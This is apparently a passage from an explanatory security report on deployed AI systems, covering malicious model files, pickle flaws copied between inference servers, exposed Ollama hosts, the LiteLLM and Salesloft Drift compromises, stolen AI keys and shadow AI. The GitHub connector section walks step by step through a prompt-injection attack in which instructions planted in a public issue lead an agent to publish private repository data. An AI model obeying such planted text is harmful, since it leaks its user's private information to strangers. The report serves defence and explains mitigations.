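A model also needs code that defines how its parameters work together. The loading library includes this code for common designs, but developers of new designs often publish their own Python files with the model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined about 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms. Hugging Face's library runs the code if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option, as in the study's example of loading DeepSeek-R1. An attacker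 could therefore publish harmless parameters in safetensors and put a malicious command in the Python file beside them.

Checking who published a model does not rule this out, because an attacker may have taken over a trusted developer's account or tampered with the files in transit or in a local cache.

Wang and colleagues describe a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that lets developers use many models through one interface. LiteLLM read a model's configuration file to get a template for formatting conversations, and a malicious template could run code on the server.

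Some other formats try to store a complete model safely, including its design. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in loading methods promoted as secure, including the "safe mode" of the Keras library. Each flaw let a model file run an attacker's code. Some of these formats describe the model in JSON, a plain-text format that cannot run by itself. But the loading library builds working objects from that description, and a malicious description can make it build something dangerous. Safetensors avoids this problem by leaving the design out, so the user has to get the code for it elsewhere.

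Researchers disagree on how to classify ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries. The safetensors study lists it among the formats that let attackers inject code. Digregorio and colleagues describe it as limited to a fixed set of operations, while Kellas and colleagues think attackers could abuse it in specific settings but know of no real attacks.

Safetensors is still clearly safer than pickle for Marlow, provided Marlow's software loads the safetensors file rather than the old pickle copy that many repositories keep alongside it. The format does not protect against the backdoors described in the previous section, because a poisoned model's parameters are ordinary numbers.

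### Unsafe code copied between inference servers

Pickle can also be dangerous when no one downloads a model file. Inference servers often divide their work among several processes that send each other messages. In 2024, Oligo Security, which sells software for monitoring running programs, found that Meta's Llama Stack read these messages with a function from the ZeroMQ messaging library that unpickles whatever it receives. Llama Stack did not check who had sent a message, so anyone who could reach the connection could send a malicious pickle and run commands on the server.

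Oligo found nearly identical code in other inference servers and called the pattern ShadowMQ. Developers had copied code from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang even begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. The projects responded differently:

- Meta replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024.
- vLLM made a newer, safe version of its engine the default in May 2025.
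- NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM began requiring each message to carry a code calculated with a secret key, also in May 2025.
- Modular switched its Max Server to a different data format in June 2025.
- SGLang's fixes were incomplete, and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable when Oligo published its report.

The Hacker News (2025) covered the report in November 2025, more than a year after Meta's repair. Fixing the original code does not fix the copies, and a firm that looks up its server in a vulnerability database may find nothing if nobody has reported the flaw in that copy. Oligo describes the problems in SGLang and Sarathi-Serve as known issues that "persist without CVEs" (entries in the public list of known software vulnerabilities).

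The Hacker News gives two severity scores for the Llama flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. The danger depends largely on whether outsiders can reach the connection. Oligo found thousands of connections open to the internet that use ZeroMQ, a general messaging library, but identified only some of them as belonging to inference servers in production. It demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Modular's server but named no victims of ShadowMQ.

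### Langflow and the US catalogue of exploited flaws

Langflow is an orchestration framework for building agents and other AI workflows. Its users can publish a workflow, or "flow", that visitors can run without logging in. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the part of Langflow that builds these public flows also accepted flows supplied by visitors. A visitor could put Python code in a flow, and Langflow would run the code on the server without a sandbox. The attack requires neither a prompt nor a response from a model.

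Langflow had earlier fixed a similar flaw, CVE-2025-3248, by requiring a login. That would not have worked for public flows, which are meant to be used without logging in. The developers fixed the new flaw in version 1.9.0.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. On 25 March 2026, it added CVE-2026-33017, a flaw in Langflow, and set a deadline of 8 April for applying the developers' remedy or discontinuing use of the product (entry reproduced in GCVE, *CVE-2026-33017*, 2026). Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (2026) gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

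CISA has since added another Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-34291. Rankiteo's *Langflow* (2026) dates the announcement to 21 May and describes the flaw as allowing a cross-origin attack through the browser. In such an attack, a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site where the visitor is logged in, such as a Langflow server.

These entries are stronger evidence of real attacks than a high severity score, which only estimates how serious an attack could be. There is evidence that attackers used these flaws outside a demonstration, which is not the case for EchoLeak. However, the entries do not identify or count the victims. Attackers may also have exploited flaws missing from the catalogue without anyone reporting it.

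### Exposed servers and cloud settings

Some servers are open to strangers even though their software has no bug. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Briefly's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* explains that changing one setting can open it to the internet.

Suppose a Marlow programmer installs Ollama on the rented server but cannot reach it from his laptop. He sets Ollama to accept outside connections and the cloud provider's firewall to admit traffic from any address. He can now reach the model from his laptop, but so can anyone else on the internet. A stranger could use the server's processors at Marlow's expense. If Marlow has also made the server's storage public, the stranger could read documents without using the model. Updating Ollama would not help,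 because the settings allow this access. Marlow would have to correct the settings or require a login to reach the server.

Scans of the whole internet find many such mistakes. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by the security vendor SentinelOne and the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days, though not all were online at once. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that about 23,000 of the hosts, or 13 per cent, accounted for most of the activity.

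Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reported a much lower earlier count of about 10,600 public hosts in September 2025. About 1,500 of them, or 14 per cent, answered at least one of the two test prompts sent to each host. A total collected over many months will include servers that were online only briefly, and may count one machine several times if its address changes, so it is a poor estimate of how many models a stranger could use on a given day.

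An exposed host might belong to a student or hobbyist, or be a decoy that researchers set up to observe attackers, so none of these figures is a count of careless firms. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that nearly a third of the 175,000 hosts were in China. The scans show that many people leave model servers open, but not what data the servers held or whether anyone misused them.

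SecurityWeek also reports SentinelOne's finding that roughly half of the hosts could execute code and interact with other systems. According to Briefly, SentinelOne based this on hosts advertising "tool-calling capabilities" in their responses. As in Marlow's assistant, an application would still have to carry out the model's requests. The responses alone do not show that such an application was connected or that an outsider could run code through it.

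Wang and colleagues looked for known flaws as well as exposure. They searched an index of internet services for 21 open-source projects and found 353,211 matches, of which 63,243 responded. They compared the versions of the responding services with published advisories and concluded that 28,870 had at least one flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. That is 45.6 per cent of the services that responded and 8.2 per cent of all the matches. Because they inferred the flaws from version numbers, they may have counted some services that had other protection, such as a filter that blocks the attack.

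### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used in their automated release process. In *LiteLLM*, HP community manager janetteguzman (2026) wrote that the attackers had hijacked a maintainer's credentials this way. The malware therefore reached users through the project's genuine page.

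The malware collected keys for logging in to other servers, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency secrets and secrets from Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers. It sent them to the attackers and tried to remain on the machine. The harmful code in version 1.82.7 was in LiteLLM's proxy server, but version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so a machine with that version could run the malware even if nobody used LiteLLM.

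This more aggressive method also exposed the attack. Integrity360 (2026), a security vendor, reports that the added file accidentally kept starting new copies of itself until it crashed a system at FutureSearch, the company that discovered the compromise. The attackers then used bots to flood the public discussion of the problem. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that someone used the owner's account to close the discussion as "not planned".

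Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says they went up at 10:39 UTC and PyPI quarantined them about 40 minutes later, and it repeated this in a later account (LiteLLM, 2026). NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives the same starting time, but it and Integrity360 put the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the packages went up.

The longer period is more credible. FutureSearch says it was the first to report the compromise to PyPI, and Integrity360 dates FutureSearch's discovery to 11:48. If PyPI had quarantined the packages after 40 minutes, it would have done so before then, at about 11:19, or at 11:32 if the 40 minutes are counted from the release of version 1.82.8 at 10:52. A firm that relied on the shorter period could wrongly rule out an installation made at noon.

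VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* reports that, according to LiteLLM, people who installed or upgraded LiteLLM from PyPI during the attack might have been affected. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a package containing the program and everything it needs to run, was safe because it specified exact versions of its components. None of these accounts names a firm that lost secrets or gives a total number of victims. Removing the malicious package does not make stolen credentials safe, so affected firms also had to replace them.

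### How far these are AI vulnerabilities

The LiteLLM attackers could have put the same malware in a package unrelated to AI. Three studies of published vulnerabilities show how many of the security problems in AI software are ordinary ones like this. Two of the studies are Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, and Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*.

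| Study | What it covered | Common flaws | Link to language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 529 flaws in 77 open-source projects | Path traversal (22.9%), injection (17.2%), poor access control (14.4%) | 18.5% specific to language-model systems |
| Shifat and colleagues | 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 | Code injection (24 cases), command injection (22), unsafe deserialisation (22) | Prompt injection in 18 of 100 sampled advisories |
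| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 flaws associated with 230 open-source components | Code and query injection among flaws that need a model | 41 flaws (1.4%) need a model's action |

Path traversal lets an attacker request a file outside the folder a program is supposed to use. Injection makes a program treat an attacker's text as code or a command. Both were common in web software long before language models.

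The shares in the last column differ mainly because the researchers used different criteria for counting flaws. Wang and colleagues counted unsafe loading of model files as specific to language-model systems. Ma and colleagues counted a flaw only if the attack required a model to do something, so they excluded model-file attacks, in which the malicious code runs before the model produces any output. Counting only flaws in how programs handle a model's output would reduce Wang and colleagues' figure from 18.5 to 4.5 per cent.

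Shifat and colleagues concluded that the advisories contained no new class of weakness specific to language models. They reached this result partly because they used categories from a standard list of software weaknesses. They also classified 100 advisories by risks specific to AI applications, and found that 20 involved a model with too much power to act and 18 involved prompt injection. The same defect can therefore be classified as an ordinary command injection under one scheme and a prompt injection under the other.

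Ma and colleagues give an example from Langroid, a framework for building agents. An attacker could get the model to write a malicious expression, which Langroid then ran as code. Of the 41 flaws that attackers could exploit only through a model, 20 involved running code or expressions the model had written.

Models may be the weak point more often than the low share of such flaws suggests. These studies covered published flaws in open-source software, and about two-thirds of those in Wang and colleagues' set came from huntr, a site that pays people to find bugs in AI software. A vulnerability record usually concerns particular versions of a program that its developers can repair. A model's general tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email does not fit that format well, although a product with that weakness may get a record, as Copilot did for EchoLeak.

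All of these are vulnerabilities in deployed AI systems, which include their servers and software. Only a small share involve how a model behaves or how a program uses its output. This distinction matters most for repairs, because Marlow can fix a path traversal flaw by installing an update, and an exposed server by changing its settings, without knowing much about AI.

Flaws that need a model can be harder to fix. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of AI models and automated repair tools, and 16 failed to repair any flaws of this kind in at least one category. On average, 72.3 per cent of the patches passed the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. If Langroid refused to run any expression written by a model, it would stop the attack but also block users' legitimate calculations.

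## Access rights, credentials and connected applications

If someone steals the key that Marlow's assistant uses for the delivery records, or tricks the assistant into using it on their behalf, they don't need a bug in the software. Even a fully updated server does whatever a valid key permits, so the harm they can do depends mainly on what the key allows.

### Authentication, authorisation and least privilege

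Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. Dana authenticates by signing in with a password and a code from her phone. The document store applies authorisation when it blocks her from opening the board papers. Under the principle of least privilege, each account has only the rights its task requires, and only while the task lasts.

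Authorisation can fail even when authentication works, so that a genuine credential gives far more access than its task requires. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* describes an October 2026 breach at Railway, which hosts applications for programmers. The intruder stole a credential meant only for tasks such as uploading packaged software. An internal system accepted it as coming from a trusted program, which exposed the stored histories of 353 builds and a copy of Railway's source code.

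An agent also needs its own identity. If Marlow's agent signs in as Dana, it can approve refunds because she can, even though it only needs to read delivery dates. The log records the agent's changes as hers, and Marlow cannot shut the agent out without locking Dana out too. A separate account solves these problems, but it can have too many rights, like the search account that reached the board papers. The safest arrangement is to include both identities in each request and allow only actions that both the agent and Dana are permitted to take.

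Many firms have not got that far. Fewer than half of the organisations in IBM's breach study actively secure their non-human identities.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its broad access rights for someone who lacks them. This can happen in software without AI. Suppose Marlow's reporting program can write to any folder on the accounts server and asks each user where to save a report. A temporary worker who has no access to the payroll file types that file's name. The program doesn't check the worker's access rights, so it overwrites the payroll file with a sales report.

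Programmers can fix this by making the program use the rights of whoever made the request. That works less well for an agent, because the person who deceives it is usually not the person it works for. When the stranger's email made Dana's assistant send out the Kestrel contracts, checking Dana's rights would not have stopped it, because she is allowed to read those contracts. An agent that reads text from strangers therefore needs narrower rights than its user has.

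### The GitHub connector

Programmers keep code on GitHub in repositories, which can be public or private. GitHub offers a connector that lets a model read and change them. In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how an outsider could use it to read private repositories. The attack takes four steps:

1. A user with a public and a private repository connects an agent to GitHub through an account that can reach both.
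2. The attacker posts an issue, which is normally a bug report or a request, in the public repository. Anyone on GitHub may do this. The issue contains instructions for the agent.
3. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues, and the agent reads the attacker's text.
4. The agent follows the instructions, reads the private repository and copies what it finds into a pull request in the public one. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and in a public repository anyone can read it.

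In harmless-looking text quoted in Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the attacker complained that the project's author was "not widely recognized" and asked for a chapter about the author based on all of the author's repositories. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, published the names of private repositories, the user's salary and the user's plans to move to South America.

This was a demonstration rather than a breach at a firm, because Invariant Labs used repositories it had set up for the purpose. It is probably also the "documented case" of a hijacked GitHub agent that Help Net Security mentioned without naming a victim.

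heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the GitHub connector works through the user's account, so it can access whatever the user can. GitHub had no bug to fix in the connector's code. A narrower permission would have prevented the leak, even if the model had still been fooled.

| Permission | What the deceived agent could do | What the user would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write in all repositories | Publish private data | Nothing |
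| Read and write in the public repository only | Publish a pointless change based on public data | The agent's help with private code under that token |
| Read all repositories but write to none | Read private data but not publish it on GitHub | The agent's help with changing code |
| One repository per session | Publish a pointless change based on public data | Tasks that need two repositories at once |

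The second option is the simplest. In *GitHub MCP exploited*, a discussion on a programmers' forum, a commenter points out that GitHub already issues tokens limited to one repository. With such a token, the deceived agent would still request the private repositories, but GitHub would refuse. Read-only access is weaker protection, because an agent that also has a mail connector could send the private data out by email.

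Invariant Labs considers limiting what tokens can access useful but too rigid. It recommends the one-repository rule, which its own product enforces. The rule suits someone who works on several projects in a day, since the agent can move to another repository in a new session. But it has to cover every function that can read a repository, including any search across all repositories.

The user could also have stopped the attack by refusing to confirm an action, since Claude Desktop, the program in the demonstration, asks for confirmation of each action by default. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow" instead. A limited token does not depend on the user's attention once it is in place.

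### Connectors as grants of authority

GitHub's connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to databases, files, websites and other tools. An MCP server is a program that gives the application a list of functions, such as "read issue" or "create pull request", and carries out the model's requests with whatever account or token the server holds. Adding one therefore gives everyone who can influence the model some influence over that account, even though it can feel like installing a feature.

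Connectors that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Willison describes the GitHub attack as a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Suppose Marlow approves one connector that reads contracts, another that reads incoming mail and a third that posts to a public support forum. An agent with all three can follow instructions in a stranger's message to fetch a contract and post it on the forum. Marlow would therefore have to review the connectors in combination.

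A firm often grants this authority through OAuth, a standard that lets one application use another without knowing the user's password. Dana signs in to the mail service and agrees to let the assistant read her mail. The service then gives the assistant an access token, which works for a limited time, and often a refresh token, which the assistant can use to get new access tokens. The service usually accepts a token from any program that presents it.

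Someone who steals such a token can bypass the model by using their own program to send the token to the mail service and request Dana's messages. The request never reaches the model or a detector for injected instructions, so neither can stop it. Dana's password and phone code do not help either, because she has already used them to authorise the token. Only the mail service can block the request, by limiting what the token allows or by detecting that the request comes from an unfamiliar place.

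An AI tool that an employee connects can also let an attacker into the employer's other systems. *Vercel Breached via Third-Party AI Tool, User Keys at Risk* (Christopher, 2026) describes an attack on the hosting company Vercel that began with Context.ai, an AI platform that a Vercel employee used. The attacker then took over the employee's Google account and reached a limited set of customers' keys.

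### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Firms put it on their websites to talk to potential customers and connect it to other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for these connections.

*Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, reports Salesloft's account of how the breach began. Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025, and stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' applications.

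Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used them to export large volumes of data from many firms' Salesforce systems from 8 August to at least 18 August. They first counted the records in each category, then retrieved accounts, sales opportunities, support cases and user details, including names, email addresses and phone numbers. Afterwards they searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

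A customer who asks for technical help may paste a password or key into the message, and the support case keeps it. An attacker with one stolen Drift token could therefore reach systems that had never been connected to Drift. Larsen and colleagues believe that these passwords and keys were the main target.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known thefts. The attackers had deleted records of their query jobs, but the logs survived, so firms could still check what data had been stolen. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The investigators advised customers to treat every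 token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. This figure is usually cited as the size of the breach, but it is not a count of firms with confirmed losses. A survey could also count the breach as several hundred AI-related incidents, even though all began with one intrusion at one supplier.

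The breach counts as an AI security incident because the attackers reached the data through an AI system's connections. None of these accounts suggests that anyone deceived Drift's model, and the theft would have worked just as well if Drift had answered visitors from a fixed script. A firm could have limited its loss by giving Drift access only to the records it needed for new sales enquiries and keeping secrets out of support cases.

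### Running models at the victim's expense

Some thieves steal access keys only to use the AI model. Suppliers charge for each use, so a thief with a company's key can run up charges on the company's account. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. It can cause a large financial loss without exposing any documents.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for this access. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), Google's researchers found that some groups break into firms while others collect and resell the stolen access. A service called Jet Night charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of advanced models, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Some victims' charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and some totals reached $1 million before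 the attackers lost access. These cases come from incidents handled by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, so they are probably more serious than average.

The attackers most often got in with a stolen cloud credential. One group instead collected keys that programmers had left in public GitHub repositories and tested them with requests too small to set off an alert.

Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes two stolen keys traced by Wiz, a cloud security vendor that Google owns. Someone tested each key within 30 minutes of the theft, but heavy use began only later:

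- One key received between 14 and 120 calls a day at first. On the fourth day, the attackers began a burst of about 800,000 calls to Amazon's model service in 30 hours, of which about 90 per cent succeeded.
- The other key had restrictions. After seven days, a single internet address made about 1.7 million calls with it in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded.

A firm that learns of such a theft promptly may therefore have several days to replace the key before the large charges begin.

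The number of calls is a poor guide to the financial loss. Wiz estimated that the two keys together incurred more than $100,000 in charges at list prices. That is at least 6 cents for each of the roughly 1.7 million successful calls. In one of Google's cases, somewhat more than 500,000 calls cost nearly $1 million, or almost $2 each. The difference may reflect more expensive models or much longer prompts. An alert based only on the number of calls could miss the more expensive attack.

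A theft from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how an organization can overlook even a large bill. ThreatCluster's *METR API Key Theft Results in $600,000 Credit Loss* dates the theft to March 2026. A METR researcher was running an AI-written app on a cloud server, and a fault in the app silently turned off authentication, which exposed it to the internet for several days. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, the attacker asked the app's agent for its key and used up $600,000 of model credits over three weeks. METR said it was slow to notice because its own experiments routinely use models heavily.

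Two of METR's problems have simple remedies. First, an agent does not need to see the key used to bill its model usage. In Marlow's assistant, the application holds the key and the model receives only text, so the model cannot reveal the key. Second, a key can have a spending limit. METR lost an average of about $29,000 a day, and a daily limit of $5,000 would have capped the three-week total at $105,000. METR has since added spending alerts, which are less restrictive but work only if someone acts on them.

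When attackers run up charges on stolen AI keys, whether the customer gets a refund depends on the supplier. In the Railway breach, attackers ran up an estimated $740,000 in charges on customers' keys. iTnews reports that Amazon and Google began refunding customers, OpenAI reviewed claims individually, and OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, enforced its no-refund policy. Railway promised to cover whatever the suppliers did not refund.

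### Fireworks AI and its customers

Fireworks AI runs open models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers. Reports in November 2026 linked it to data thefts from Uber, the note-taking service Notion and the coding tool Cursor. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, confirms from the company's notice that Fireworks suffered two intrusions.

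Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October. An outsider had used the company's internal credentials to reach keys, tokens and other secrets that customers had stored for evaluation jobs. In the second, on 24 October, attackers entered Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider that hosted the machines. Fireworks initially reported no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' datasets or models. Its update of 9 November said that the attackers had obtained account and billing information and, for a limited number of customers, secrets, datasets and unfinished model weights. The company had not explained how its credentials were first stolen.

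Security engineer Marc David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, compares the customers' accounts:

- Uber reported that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials on 7 October to read driving licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the supplier. Uber's alerts did not go off. Inc. Russia puts the number of drivers Uber is notifying at nearly 150,000.
- Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained other credentials, which the attacker used to plant a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor's marketplace served it for about 11 hours on 29 October.
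- Notion found that the exposed data included chat transcripts from its AI assistant. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that they came from fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces.

*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (Yang, 2026) reports Fireworks' statement that there was no evidence of leaked prompts or answers from its model service. This statement and Notion's account may both be true, although they seem to conflict. Notion also used Fireworks to classify conversations for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. The transcripts could have leaked from the datasets used for that classification, while prompts sent to the live service stayed safe.

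The intrusions at Fireworks and the losses at all three customers are well supported, since each company has acknowledged its own part. It is less certain that one attacker caused them all. Marc David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion was behind the three incidents. Inc. Russia dates the start of the Fireworks incident to 23 October, but that cannot be right for Uber, because the attacker had read Uber's data more than two weeks earlier.

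Fireworks blames a criminal group that sells stolen access to models. Other platforms had similar incidents at the time. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) listed nine platforms that had disclosed incidents during October, and Wiz's list soon grew to at least 14. According to Infobae, Wiz found no common vulnerability and not enough evidence to attribute all the incidents to one group.

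Fireworks warned Uber of the problem on 9 October but did not warn Notion until 2 November. If the first intrusion exposed a customer's key, a warning after 27 days would come long after the heavy use that Wiz observed on days four and seven. Customers can rely less on prompt warnings by issuing keys that expire, work only from the supplier's known addresses and open only the data the supplier needs.

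### What IBM's access-control figures can show

IBM reports that 92 per cent of the organisations with an attack on their AI models or applications lacked proper AI access controls. It also reports that only 40 per cent of organisations used access controls on AI models and data. Since about 20 per cent had such an attack, these figures imply two breach rates:

Rate without controls = (0.92 × 0.20) ÷ 0.60 = 30.7 per cent

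Rate with controls = (0.08 × 0.20) ÷ 0.40 = 4 per cent

For every 1,000 firms like those in the study, the counts would be:

| | AI breach | No AI breach | All firms | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access controls | 184 | 416 | 600 | 31% |
| Access controls | 16 | 384 | 400 | 4% |

On this reading, firms without access controls were nearly eight times as likely to have an AI breach as firms with them. But this assumes that IBM's two figures define access controls the same way. One figure covers "proper" controls and the other covers any use of controls, so a firm with a badly configured login system could lack proper controls but still count as using them. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) blurs this distinction, since its headline says that firms "lacked" controls while its text calls their controls "inadequate".

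The difference could reverse the result. Suppose that half of the 184 firms that lacked proper controls used some controls. The group with controls would then have 108 breaches among 400 firms (27 per cent), and the group without would have 92 among 600 (about 15 per cent). The two rates would be equal if 64 of the 184 firms, about a third, had used some controls.

Hindsight could also raise the 92 per cent figure. After an intruder has used an account to reach an AI system, almost anyone would conclude that the firm had not properly controlled the account's rights, though a firm with identical settings and no intruder might consider its controls good. If every firm that had a breach judged its controls improper for that reason alone, the figure would be 100 per cent, regardless of how much controls affected the risk of a breach.

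Other differences between firms could distort the comparison in either direction. Firms with access controls may also have more security staff, who prevent breaches in other ways. But firms that barely use AI have little reason to control access to it and little AI to attack, which would lower the breach rate among firms without controls. Because every firm in the study had suffered some data breach, neither rate applies to firms in general.

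Access controls may therefore have a large benefit, but IBM's figures cannot measure it. A better study would record every firm's controls in the same way before any breach, then compare what happened to the firms over the following year. Until then, individual cases are better evidence because an investigator can trace which permission the attacker used. In the GitHub demonstration, for example, a token limited to one repository would have stopped the leak.

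### Unknown agents and agents that nobody retires

A firm cannot limit the rights of an agent it does not know about. In the Token Security survey, 82 per cent of respondents had found previously unknown AI agents in their organisations. The Paypers reports that 41 per cent had done so more than once. They most often found these agents in internal automation or scripts (51 per cent) and on language-model platforms, including custom tools and plugins (47 per cent).

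Yet 68 per cent were confident that they could monitor their agents. If both percentages refer to all respondents, at least half were confident and had found an unknown agent (68 + 82 − 100 = 50). The two answers can be consistent, because someone who has just found a hidden agent may think that the monitoring works, although finding some agents does not show how many remain hidden.

Only 21 per cent of the organisations had a formal process for retiring agents. The report from Token Security, which sells products for managing agents' identities, uses the term "retirement debt" for agents that have outlived their purpose but keep their permissions and credentials. Organisations without a formal process may still remove old agents; a small firm, for example, may just delete an account when a project ends. The survey did not count old agents or link them to particular incidents.

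Suppose Marlow tests an agent that handles returns and abandons it after three months, but the agent's token still gives access to every customer's address. An attacker who finds the token in an old script can use it a year later, and no one at Marlow is likely to be watching the agent's log. If Marlow had set the token to expire at the end of the trial, the token would have stopped working even if everyone forgot about it.

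## Staff use of unapproved AI tools

Marlow can cancel a forgotten agent's token because it issued the token, but it can't cancel a chatbot account that Dana opened with her private email address and uses to edit letters to suppliers. Such a tool is shadow AI if the employer hasn't approved it, so the same chatbot can be shadow AI at Marlow and an approved tool at Kestrel.

### Forms of shadow AI

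The best-documented form of unapproved use is a personal account on a public chatbot. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a browser security company that Akamai bought. At LayerX's customers, 47.1 per cent of AI conversations took place under a personal identity. Even a work email address does not guarantee that the firm controls the account, because 14.4 per cent of conversations under a corporate identity ran on a personal plan instead of the firm's licence. In total, about 55 per cent of conversations (47.1 + 0.144 × 52.9) fell outside a business licence.

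A browser extension can collect data without anyone pasting it. An extension that summarises web pages needs permission to read them, and if that permission covers every site, it can also read a customer record that an employee has open. NetSec.news' *Shadow AI-Linked Data Breaches Increase Costs and Insider Incident Losses* also lists AI notetakers as shadow AI. They summarise sensitive meetings, creating records outside the firm.

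Shadow AI can also appear inside software that the firm has approved. Suppose Marlow approved its video-call program years ago, and its maker later adds an AI summary feature. If a sales manager switches the feature on, recordings may go to a model supplier that Marlow never assessed, even though Marlow's list of approved programs stays the same.

Finally, an employee may build an agent, for instance by writing a short script that connects a model to her mailbox. Unlike a chatbot account, the agent keeps running while she is on holiday.

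A firm that checks only for the best-known chatbots will miss many tools. In LayerX's data, the four most popular AI applications reached more than 20 per cent of staff on average, but those ranked below tenth reached less than 5 per cent, and the thirtieth had almost no users.

### Where pasted text goes

Suppose Dana pastes Kestrel's price list into her personal chatbot account and asks how it differs from last year's. The prices can reach outsiders in several ways:

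1. The browser sends the list to the chatbot's provider. Marlow has no contract with the provider for this account.
2. The provider saves the conversation in Dana's history and may keep further copies in its logs, for example to investigate abuse. Anyone who steals her chatbot password can read the history. Dana can also still read it after she leaves Marlow, which can close her work accounts but not this one.
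3. The provider may train a later model on the conversation, depending on its terms and Dana's settings. A stranger would see the prices only if that model memorised and reproduced them.
4. Dana may create a link to show the conversation to a colleague. Anyone who obtains the link may be able to open it, and if search engines index the page, strangers can find it by searching.

Akamai claims that providers were using text from work addresses on free plans to train public models. LayerX's data shows which plan an employee used, but not what the provider did with the text. A single price list is also probably least likely to leak through training, because models mostly memorise text that occurs many times.

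When this becomes a breach depends on the definition. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) counts any event in which confidential records are "potentially put at risk", so sending the list is already a breach. Under the stricter definition in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), there may be no breach until someone opens Dana's history or the shared link.

### What IBM's 43 per cent is a share of

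IBM's 2025 study asked 600 breached organisations, "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?" Twenty per cent said yes, 69 per cent said no and 11 per cent were unsure.

ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the 2026 figure as 43 per cent of the sample, which would be about 259 of 602 organisations. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) called it a share of security incidents, and Callahan (2026), in *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches*, called it a share of all security breaches. Neither description fits the 2025 question, which each organisation answers once regardless of how many incidents it has had. If IBM asked the same question in 2026, ComplexDiscovery's reading is correct.

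A yes answer also does not establish that shadow AI caused the breach that put the organisation in the study. A firm might lose customer records through a stolen password in May and discover an unapproved AI notetaker in June. IBM's 2025 report blurs this distinction too by stating that shadow AI incidents "accounted for 20% of breaches". The 2025 study covered only breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, so Dana's price list alone would not have qualified Marlow for the sample.

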